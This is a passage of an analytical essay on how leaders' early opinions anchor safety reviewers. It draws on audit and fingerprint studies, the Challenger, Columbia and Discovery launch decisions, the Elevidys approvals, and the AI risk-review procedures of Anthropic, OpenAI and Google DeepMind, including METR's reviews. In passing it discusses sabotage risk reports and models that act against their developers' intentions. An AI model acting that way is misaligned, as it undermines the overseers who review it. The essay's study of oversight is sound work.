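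The study had only five participants and no comparison group who re-judged old cases without a misleading story. That comparison matters because examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without one. In a follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave six examiners eight of their own old cases each. The examiners reversed themselves in four of the 24 comparisons that came with a misleading context, such as a suspect's confession, and in two of the 24 that came without one. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to prove that the context had an effect.

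In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage of the ACE-V Methodology*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) compared three groups of fingerprint specialists. The first group compared prints without seeing an earlier conclusion. The second saw a report with a suggested conclusion, and the third believed they were verifying the work of an internationally known examiner. Specialists in the second and third groups gave fewer definite answers than those in the first, and made fewer mistakes. Laypeople who did a similar task were more easily influenced than the specialists, and often followed a wrong suggestion.

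This is the best evidence here against assuming that professionals always follow a verdict they know about. The specialists seem to have become careful when they saw an eminent name. However, they could answer that a comparison was inconclusive, and a safety reviewer often cannot. If the form offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a reviewer who has become less sure must still choose one, and "acceptable" is easier to choose after a remark like "looks fine".

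### From auditors and examiners to AI reviewers

An AI safety review is more like an auditor's going-concern judgement than a fingerprint comparison. Safety reviewers and auditors both weigh mixed evidence about something that has not happened yet, and both work under a superior who would find one answer more convenient. A fingerprint comparison, by contrast, already has a correct answer, and researchers can test examiners on prints whose source the researchers know.

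None of the audit experiments shows that superiors made the verdicts worse. They measured agreement, and most of the cases had no correct answer to compare the verdicts with. A partner who doubts a client's survival may well be right, in which case auditors who lean towards that view may be more accurate. The experiments do show that subordinates' judgements were not independent of their superiors' views. The auditors also worked on short written cases, and in Taiwan many were near the start of their careers. A senior safety researcher with other job offers may have less to fear from disagreeing.

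AI reviewers are less likely than auditors to learn of their mistakes. An auditor who passes a failing company may read about its bankruptcy within the year, but a reviewer who passes an unsafe model will usually hear nothing. She therefore has little chance to discover that she judges evidence too leniently after hearing the chief executive's view.

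## Records of launch and approval decisions in spaceflight and medicine

NASA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have left unusually full records of some disputed decisions. Testimony and memos show what senior people said and when, which reviewers had yet to judge, and what those reviewers then did. Before two space shuttle disasters, reviewers' doubts faded or never became a firm objection. In two other cases, a shuttle launch in 2006 and a drug approval in 2024, the objections stayed on file and a senior official openly went ahead despite them.

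### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had to certify them as ready for each flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, reconstructed the evening before the launch almost hour by hour.

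That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned how cold the night in Florida would be. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). In a first call at 5.45 pm, Florida time, they suggested waiting until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager on the call, heard a recommendation to delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, who was also on the call, heard only questions that needed looking into.

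The main teleconference began at 8.45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber would be stiffer and would seal more slowly. The coldest launch so far had let the most soot past the first O-ring. Someone objected that a launch at 75°F had let soot through too, and Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify his concern. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

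Thiokol's recommendation was still independent at this point, because its staff had written it before NASA's managers reacted. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then rejected the reasoning and argued that the second O-ring would hold if the cold slowed the first. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

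That addition in effect gave Thiokol a veto. Nobody had ordered the company to approve the launch, and Thiokol could probably have stopped it by repeating what it had just said. Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the private discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, opened the discussion by saying that a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching, using photographs and a sketch, until they felt nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and read out reasons to launch. Reinartz asked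 whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund said he changed his mind partly because NASA's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, a reasonable question when an expert disagrees. He also said that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Mason said Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him and would probably have affected the engineers more than the managers. But the managers changed their position even though the two engineers who spoke up did not.

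The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the first verdict. Around midnight Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings because he considered the question settled at his level. The launch director, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters and Aldrich all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

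The next morning, a second contractor gave its warning less clearly than it had intended. Rockwell feared that ice on the launch pad might damage the shuttle's orbiter, which it had built. The head of its shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to fly. At a 9 am meeting, Aldrich asked the NASA managers for their positions first, and all of them favoured launching. After hearing them, Robert Glaysher of Rockwell said that his company could not assure that it was safe to fly, but Aldrich did not take this as a refusal.

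The Commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous and found that ice had not caused the accident. Glaysher might have said the same thing if Aldrich had asked him first, since a Rockwell vice president in California was just as guarded on the telephone. Still, someone who speaks after several colleagues have said yes has more reason to give an answer that could be taken as either yes or no.

### Vaughan's account of the same evening

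The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* uses to analyse the teleconference. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each time engineers and managers had studied the damage, judged it acceptable and flown again. Each safe return made the next damaged seal seem more ordinary, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people on the teleconference mostly followed their usual routines, which for Marshall meant challenging contractors hard and asking for numbers, and Thiokol's numbers were weak. She did not think that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under pressure.

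Much of the Commission's own evidence fits this. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The readiness certificate that Thiokol signed on 9 January 1986 did not mention the O-rings. Hardy testified that the discussion on the eve of the launch was much like those in many earlier reviews. But Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before.

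The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Vaughan explains why a limit of 53°F already seemed unreasonable to Mulloy and Hardy when the call began, and the Commission explains why Thiokol abandoned it before midnight. If Vaughan is right, though, rules about when leaders may speak have limited effect. Years of safe flights had given managers at both Thiokol and NASA the same lenient view of damaged seals, and that view could influence them without anyone stating it. Even so, if Hardy had withheld his reaction until Thiokol had put its recommendation in writing, his respect for a contractor's refusal might have stopped the launch.

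### Columbia, 2003

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The managers formed their view before they had the evidence, and that view affected how much the engineers could collect.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, the shuttle's designers had considered foam loss dangerous. Even a light press of a thumbnail could mark parts of the heat shield. But shuttles kept returning despite losing foam. The Board's *History As Cause* (2003), which draws on Vaughan's work, reports that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Managers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights.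 After a large piece came off in October 2002, they let the next shuttle fly without fixing the cause. Calling Columbia's foam strike dangerous would have cast doubt on that decision too.

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, and several wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Board's account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists three separate requests for images and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, told a meeting on 21 January that the foam was not really a factor during the flight, because there was not much anyone could do about it. The next day she asked who needed the images, found nobody who said they were mandatory, and ended the effort to get them.

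At that point the engineers on the Debris Assessment Team were still working out how bad the damage might be. To get photographs, the team had to show that it needed them, which was hard to do without photographs. The Board saw the same reversal of the burden of proof as before Challenger, with engineers having to prove the shuttle was unsafe. On 24 January the team presented an analysis with large uncertainties, and the managers concluded there was no threat to the flight. The people who had asked for images had also used separate channels and never pooled what they knew, much like groups facing a hidden profile.

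Thiokol's managers reversed a verdict their engineers had already reached, whereas Columbia's engineers never got the evidence they needed to reach a sound one. In the earlier model, Ham's view made the reviewers' own reading, R, less accurate, whatever weight they gave her opinion. Even if the Columbia team had filed its verdict before hearing Ham's, it would still have had no photographs. Turner's auditors, who examined fewer items when their superior trusted the client, had a mild version of the same problem. To prevent this, a company has to stop the person who favours release from also deciding which tests the reviewers may have.

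### The independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that barriers within NASA had stifled professional differences of opinion, and that an informal chain of command had developed outside the organization's rules. It recommended an independent technical authority, made up of engineers outside the shuttle programme. Only this authority could set technical standards or waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

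These powers would have mattered before Challenger. Mulloy was responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, and he also waived the constraint on them. His project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich never received the reports that should have alerted him.

NASA gave the role to its chief engineer, who at first delegated it to individual engineers holding formal warrants. The agency soon replaced the warrants with a line of authority through the engineering departments at its centres. Engineers in that line do not answer to the programme they are checking and can appeal as far as the NASA administrator, who can still overrule them. The reform therefore strengthened reviewers' independence of position and gave them some authority, but it did little for their independence of information, because programme managers could still tell reviewers which answer they hoped for.

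### Discovery, 2006

Chris Scolese was NASA's chief engineer when the agency prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery in summer 2006. The dispute was again about foam, this time on the "ice-frost ramps" that covered brackets on the fuel tank. Many engineers wanted to rate the danger "probable/catastrophic". According to *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (Harwood, 2006), this rating meant that foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the programme's 17 remaining flights.

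At a two-day review that ended on 17 June, Scolese and NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted to delay the launch until engineers had redesigned the ramps. Mike Griffin, the administrator, disagreed with the rating and approved a 1 July launch. Harwood's *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* reports that Scolese and O'Connor added handwritten notes to the Certificate of Flight Readiness. Despite their "no-go" votes, they did not oppose Griffin's decision, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the space station until a rescue. According to Spaceflight Now, no shuttle had previously flown with a system that NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

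When they voted, Scolese and O'Connor knew at least that NASA was working towards a July launch with the old ramps. In a NASA announcement, Griffin described the review as one of the most open meetings he had seen since returning to the agency. Having won the argument, he could easily be generous, but the certificate supports his description.

Two days after the review, NASA (2006) published a joint statement in which Scolese and O'Connor still said the ramps should be redesigned before the flight, but emphasised that they expected the crew to return safely. The certificate recorded their position more bluntly. Some news reports said they opposed the launch and others said they did not. Both were partly right, since the two men had voted against it and then accepted it.

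Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely, but that is little evidence of who was right. If "probable" meant a 50% chance of catastrophe over 17 equally risky flights, the chance on any one flight would be about 4%. A safe landing was therefore very likely even if Scolese and O'Connor had judged the risk correctly. Griffin could also have accepted their assessment and still thought one flight worth the risk.

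### Elevidys, 2023 and 2024

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Peter Marks, who then led the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, approved it twice against his reviewers' advice.

In 2023 Marks learned that the reviewers were leaning towards rejection and pushed for a meeting of outside advisers, according to press reports cited by BioPharma Dive. He also urged the reviewers to consider videos of boys who seemed to move better after treatment, as Pink Sheet's *Let's Go To The Video* reports. The advisers voted 8–6 in favour, but the reviewers still did not recommend approval. In his 2023 *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks agreed with most of the reviewers' assessment but thought the results in four- and five-year-olds were good enough for accelerated approval. This allowed the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, to sell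 the treatment for that age group while a larger trial tested whether it worked.

That trial, with 125 boys, missed its main goal. After a year, treated boys had gained only 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a movement scale. If the treatment did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The treated boys did somewhat better on secondary measures. For example, their time to stand up from the floor improved by 0.64 seconds more than the placebo group's.

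Singer and Wang (2024), in *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*, recommended rejection. They explained that Sarepta had not planned in advance how to allow for testing several measures at once, so nobody could reliably tell the secondary results from chance. In his second memo, Marks called the same results "compelling". In June 2024 he extended approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. Sarepta had supplied data on only eight patients who could not walk.

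By then the reviewers could easily guess what Marks would favour. He had overruled them a year earlier and, according to BioPharma Dive, had been telling patient groups about the FDA's flexibility on treatments like this one. Three review teams and two senior officials recommended rejection anyway. In their review, dated two days before the approval, Singer and Wang noted that Marks was overriding the team and that the team had not reviewed his memo, but they did not change their recommendation.

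This is good evidence that reviewers can resist a leader's known preference. It may have helped that they had a fairly clear standard, which was whether the trial met its main goal. A clear standard also seemed to help the auditors in Duh and colleagues' experiments. Unlike Heron's reviewers, the FDA's reviewers also had outside readers. The agency publishes its reviews, so a reviewer who changed a verdict to please Marks would have had to defend the new reasoning to other statisticians.

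Openly overruling reviewers also has drawbacks. Another FDA official, Janet Woodcock, overruled reviewers on a different Sarepta drug in 2016, and BioPharma Dive reports that several of them left afterwards. An organisation that keeps overruling its sceptics may lose them. Overruling can also rule out what the sceptics wanted to do instead. The two senior officials who disagreed with Marks would have asked for another trial, but said that his approval had made one "infeasible", according to Advisory Board (2024).

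In 2025 two Elevidys patients died after acute liver failure. Both could not walk, so they were in the group that Marks had added to the approval against the reviewers' advice. After a third death, in a trial of a related Sarepta treatment for another disease, the FDA asked the company to stop distributing Elevidys. In November 2025 the agency approved a prominent warning about liver injury and again limited the treatment to patients who can walk.

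These deaths do not by themselves prove the reviewers right, because their main objection was that Elevidys had not been shown to work, and they and Marks had agreed about its safety. In January 2026 Sarepta announced that, three years after treatment, patients who could walk were declining much more slowly than patients outside the trial, as BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports. Marks himself had found this kind of comparison unhelpful in 2023. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) expects the first results from a further group of patients in early 2027. Anyone can read both sides' reasons from 2024 and compare them with what happened.

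### How inquiries choose their cases

Case histories are useful for showing the order of events. The Rogers Commission established that Thiokol recommended against launching, heard NASA's reaction and changed its recommendation, all within a few hours. Few experiments involve decisions this serious. But four cases cannot show how often a leader's early view changes a verdict, or how often the change does harm.

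Investigators mostly study disasters. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Board, said in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* that a report on everything NASA did well would have been thicker. Suppose managers make their hopes clear before 90 of every 100 launches, and this has no effect. About nine in ten disasters would still follow such a remark, and investigators would find it in the testimony each time. Measuring the effect would require comparing launches where managers spoke early with similar ones where they kept quiet. If Hardy was right that the Challenger teleconference resembled many earlier discussions, contractors may have given way in some of those too without anyone investigating, and NASA's managers may sometimes have been right.

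Investigators also know the outcome. After the accident, Boisjoly's soot photographs looked like an obvious warning, but on the night of the decision, those deciding had to weigh them against the soot from a warm launch and 24 successful flights. Witnesses knew the outcome too, and had reputations to protect. Mulloy could not remember when he had made a much-quoted remark about waiting until April to launch, and said that people had taken it out of context.

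The Discovery and Elevidys cases are a biased sample for the opposite reason. They became news because the reviewers refused to agree and someone recorded it. If O'Connor and Scolese had quietly adopted Griffin's view before the review, they would have signed the certificate without recording an objection, and nobody would have had a reason to study that launch.

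## What AI companies' rules and records show

AI companies publish their approval procedures and some of their risk assessments, but seldom what anyone said in the meetings before a release. Outsiders can learn the intended order of the steps, and sometimes how a review went, but rarely when an executive first expressed an opinion. There is therefore much less evidence about AI companies than about NASA or the FDA.

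### From draft to decision at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide what it means for the company's plans. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, then learn of these decisions.

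| Step | Who acts | What they have in front of them |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Anthropic's subject experts | The test results and other evidence |
| Feedback | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | The draft |
| Decision | The chief executive and the RSO | The report, the internal feedback and any external feedback |
| Notification | The board and the trust | The report, the decision and the internal feedback |
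| External review, if there is one | One or more outside organisations | The report, with almost nothing redacted |

Under Anthropic's rules on procedure, external review and governance, the decision comes after the feedback, as it should. But the rules do not stop an executive from giving an opinion before the feedback arrives, or from commenting on an early draft. Heron's company also made its formal decision after the feedback, but its chief executive had spoken on Wednesday, two days before the reviewers wrote.

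The RSO may find it particularly hard to hide a leaning, because the same person interprets the policy and approves the result. If the drafters ask halfway through their work whether a borderline finding crosses a threshold, the RSO has to answer, and the drafters can often guess the eventual verdict from that answer. Some of this is unavoidable, because somebody has to interpret the rules.

Anthropic asks the people who give internal feedback to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. This resembles "consider the opposite", the technique that made car experts rely less on a suggested price, so it may reduce the influence of the draft's conclusion. But reviewers can list weaknesses without giving their own verdict. Heron's reviewer could write two good pages about the unfinished safeguard tests and never record her own risk score of 6. The drafters might then add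 a paragraph on limitations and keep their rating unchanged.

Under Anthropic's rules, her two pages would at least reach the board, because the chief executive and RSO must pass on the internal feedback. Heron's chief executive told the directors only that the reviewers agreed. Anthropic's board and trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks from other companies' models.

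Many of the policy's other safeguards protect staff from pressure. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and do not have to report them to the RSO. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the RSO. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report breaches from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Heron's reviewers would have had little use for these reporting channels, because a chief executive who says that a model "looks fine" has broken no rule. About once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it cannot check the timing of executives' opinions because the policy has no rule about it.

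### Releases between Risk Reports

The five steps in the table apply to Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not publish with every new model. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The RSO must also approve release decisions that depend on the company's risk assessments. The policy does not specify who should comment on such an analysis before the RSO approves it, or whether the board should see the comments.

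A single release like Heron's could therefore get a less formal review than the periodic report that later covers it. Staff may well do more than the policy requires. But a rule about when leaders may share their views that covered only Risk Reports would not apply to many release decisions.

Anthropic's policy requires a second look at some decisions to use a model inside the company. If Anthropic made such a decision between two reports, it must explain in the next report how it decided and whether the decision still seems reasonable given what it has learned since. This review is useful for catching bad luck and bad forecasts, but it is a weak check on a leader's early influence, because the reviewers know what the company decided and have usually seen months pass without a catastrophe.

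### Changing the standard

A leader can also influence a verdict by changing the rule that reviewers apply. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. In July 2026 Anthropic settled an unclear case by deciding that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company admitted that the threshold had been hard to define.

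The chief executive and the RSO propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) expects AI companies to modify a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

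Changing a threshold does not anchor or pressure a reviewer. It is also fairly honest, because the company publishes each new version with a list of changes, so anyone can object. If Heron's chief executive had openly raised the company's limit on help with laboratory procedures, the board would have known the standard had moved. The board had no such warning when the chief executive said the model looked fine.

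A clear threshold helps reviewers resist a leader's known preference, as the FDA's reviewers did with Elevidys, but Anthropic's thresholds are becoming less clear. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In the audit experiments, a superior's opinion had the most room to influence subjective judgements of this kind.

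### When outsiders see the report

Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment. It requires them only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any other time. The choice of reviewer requires the trust's approval.

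Under Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers, neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company. Those people and their superiors also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The company should also avoid organisations that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income and reputation.

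Anthropic's rules make outside reviewers' information less independent of senior leaders' views. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers get it within a week of the board and trust, and then have 30 days to comment in public. They therefore start from a finished document whose conclusion both executives already support. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews completed before the board and trust begin theirs. Depending on when the reviewers start, they could then also give their opinion before the chief executive approves the report.

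Outside reviewers also start from the company's argument. Anthropic asks them whether its report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, whether they disagree with any of the main claims, and how the company could reduce the risks. Reviewers can call a risk "medium" where Anthropic called it "low", but Anthropic doesn't ask them for a rating before they have read its own.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

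OpenAI separates the recommendation from the decision more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends whether the safeguards suffice for a release. Leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The SAG therefore has to reach a conclusion, which Anthropic's internal commenters do not. If leadership rejects the SAG's recommendation, the board can ask about an explicit disagreement.

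But this order, like Anthropic's, does not keep a leader's opinion from reaching the SAG before it makes its recommendation. A leader can hint at the answer he expects and later approve the SAG's recommendation, and the record will look the same as if he had said nothing.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* require a governance body inside Google to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. A committee's decision depends a lot on who speaks first at its meetings. At the meeting about ice on Challenger's launch pad, Rockwell's representative gave his guarded warning only after every NASA manager had favoured launching.

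The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to give risk staff enough independence for an unbiased assessment, but it lets companies decide when a leader may comment. A company with good reporting lines could therefore satisfy the code even if its chief executive gave an opinion at the start of every review.

### A survey of sixteen employees

One of Anthropic's assessments is unusually well documented because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined it in detail. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. The worry is that a model able to do scientists' work could speed up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, was too capable for most of the tests designed to measure this ability. According to METR's *Review of “Risks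 from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A verdict of "acceptable" similarly hides what a reviewer knows. METR recommended adding an answer for chances below 1%, or letting staff write in any percentage.

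The survey's wording also showed which answer was expected. Its title named the risk level at issue, and its introduction described the survey to staff as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this label might bias employees towards understating what the model could do, and asked for more neutral wording in future.

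This is the closest thing to a preliminary view in these documents, because people read what their employer expected before they gave their own judgement. It still differs from Heron's case in that no senior leader's name was attached to the label, and METR classed the problem as minor. No one knows how a similar group would have answered a neutral version, so an anchoring index can't be calculated.

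Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities after reflection. The company reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

Asking people what they meant is reasonable, and necessary when a question is badly worded, but Anthropic asked only one side. If two of the other 11 had also misread the question, but in the direction that made the model look weaker, nobody would have discovered their mistake. Corrections could then only lower the apparent risk, even if everyone involved was honest. Messaging all 16, or a random few from each side, would have avoided this.

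METR also raised the possibility of pressure, since employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that the messages had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the messages. One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) treated counting this person among those who saw no problem as a significant issue. It dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

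METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By the time it finished, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results for the model. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the survey was poor evidence for it.

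Anthropic also made a stronger claim in the report's summary than in its detailed argument. The summary described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to automate research fully, but in the passage that METR examined, Anthropic claimed only that the model had not reached that point and was not very close to it. A reviewer who began with the summary would have read the stronger claim first.

### How independent METR was

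METR did not work for Anthropic, but its review was not blind. It knew that Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, and the material it received included one of the company's internal reviews of the same report. It could therefore read a first reviewer's opinion before finishing its own, as the second fingerprint examiner in the Mayfield case could. But METR also had its own measurements, much like an examiner who had compared the prints independently before hearing about the match.

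METR began the official review on 6 March 2026. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. Throughout, its reviewers could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff on a shared Slack channel. Anthropic could have vetoed publication because the two organisations were still trying out the process, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

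A company's right to veto publication can influence what a reviewer writes, even if the company never uses it. METR said that it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed several companies, none of which had the right to approve its publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but warned that the project was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows formal external reviewers to publish anything except confidential information.

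METR helps to preserve independent opinions by publishing its original reviews alongside its updated ones. It published its review of the text it first received and a second review that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can see that METR dropped one significant criticism and one minor one in the second review, and why. METR (2026) had done the same in March for an earlier Anthropic report about sabotage by Opus 4.6, publishing separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. If METR had published only the later reviews, Anthropic's reports would have seemed to need less correction than they did.

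Inside Anthropic, the Stress-Testing Team has played a similar part. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from models that the company was already using and selling. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published under their names together with one from METR. According to Anthropic (2025), the report team finished its main draft on 20 August 2025, sent it to the reviewers and then edited it in response to their reviews. The final version appeared on 28 October.

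Publishing signed reviews makes it harder to pressure reviewers privately, as it probably did at the FDA. The order of work did less to protect their independence, because the reviewers read a draft with Anthropic's conclusion before writing their reviews. A second opinion also needs good access to evidence, and the reviewers had it. Both internal and external reviewers saw passages that Anthropic had hidden from the public, and could say whether the company was right to hide them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, described much the same arrangement.

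### Short reviews before internal use

The pilot review took about ten weeks from main draft to publication, and METR's review of the automated research section took more than seven. Both dealt with models already in use. Reviews before a company starts to use a new model can be far shorter. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it deployed Mythos Preview more widely among its own staff as an agent, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank.

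Section 2.18 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a review of this kind. As thezvi summarises it, the review was much shorter than a full one and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. The report also covers Model 2, an unreleased system for internal use only that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic began with a limited deployment of Model 2 in places where the company had better controls.

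A leader's view can spread easily in a short discussion among senior people, because they have little time to study the evidence first and can hear what the others think before committing to a judgement. In the hidden-profile experiments, such groups often failed to bring up information that only one member had. But the summary does not record who attended, who spoke first or whether anyone wrote down a verdict beforehand, so it shows only that anchoring could have happened in the review.

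Anthropic considered the short duration a practical necessity because a long review would delay internal testing, which produces some of the evidence that later reviewers need. Mowshowitz was very pleased that a formal review happened at all, but he objected that internal use may be the most dangerous stage, in which case the main review should come before it. Starting with a limited deployment is a reasonable compromise. US bank regulators recommend something similar when a bank has to use a model before it has finished checking the model.

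The August report also contains evidence that such reviews don't always lean towards the convenient answer. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz would have been inclined to choose "medium". He also doubted that these labels had strict definitions, and without them a reviewer can change the label without contradicting any test results.

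### Mistakes that nobody had noticed

Some of the worst problems in the August report were filtering errors, unrelated to whether leaders or reviewers gave their views first. According to thezvi's commentary, Anthropic discovered that one stream of contractor traffic had run without its filters for dangerous biology because it was labeled for internal use. The error lasted almost a year and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. In another case, Anthropic had misconfigured a filter that should have kept certain transcripts out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

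Two reviewers who had never heard an executive's opinion would still have assumed that those filters worked, which is the shared error in the earlier model. If an AI company had to choose between hiding its chief executive's view and checking that its safeguards were switched on, it should check the safeguards. But it can do both, and hiding the view takes much less effort.

### Claude's reviews

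The August report includes an official review of the document by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude pointed to weaknesses in the company's argument that its tests could still be trusted, and drew attention to a section that Anthropic had redacted in full. Mowshowitz cited both points in his commentary, so the review was some help to an outside reader. Anthropic has also included a section called "Claude's review of this assessment" in one of its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

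Claude read Anthropic's text before judging it, and language models are sensitive to the opinions they are shown. The review is therefore relevant to anchoring, though it does not show how large the effect was. A new instance of Claude given only the evidence would have provided a more independent reading. Claude faces little pressure in the ordinary sense because it has no job to lose, but Anthropic trained it and chose what it would read. A company that counted such a review as a second opinion would also be relying on one of its models to judge an assessment of very similar models.

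The trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one for the next report. The August report had feedback from people inside the company and from a model the company had built. The outsiders who wrote about it worked from the redacted version.

### A launch party

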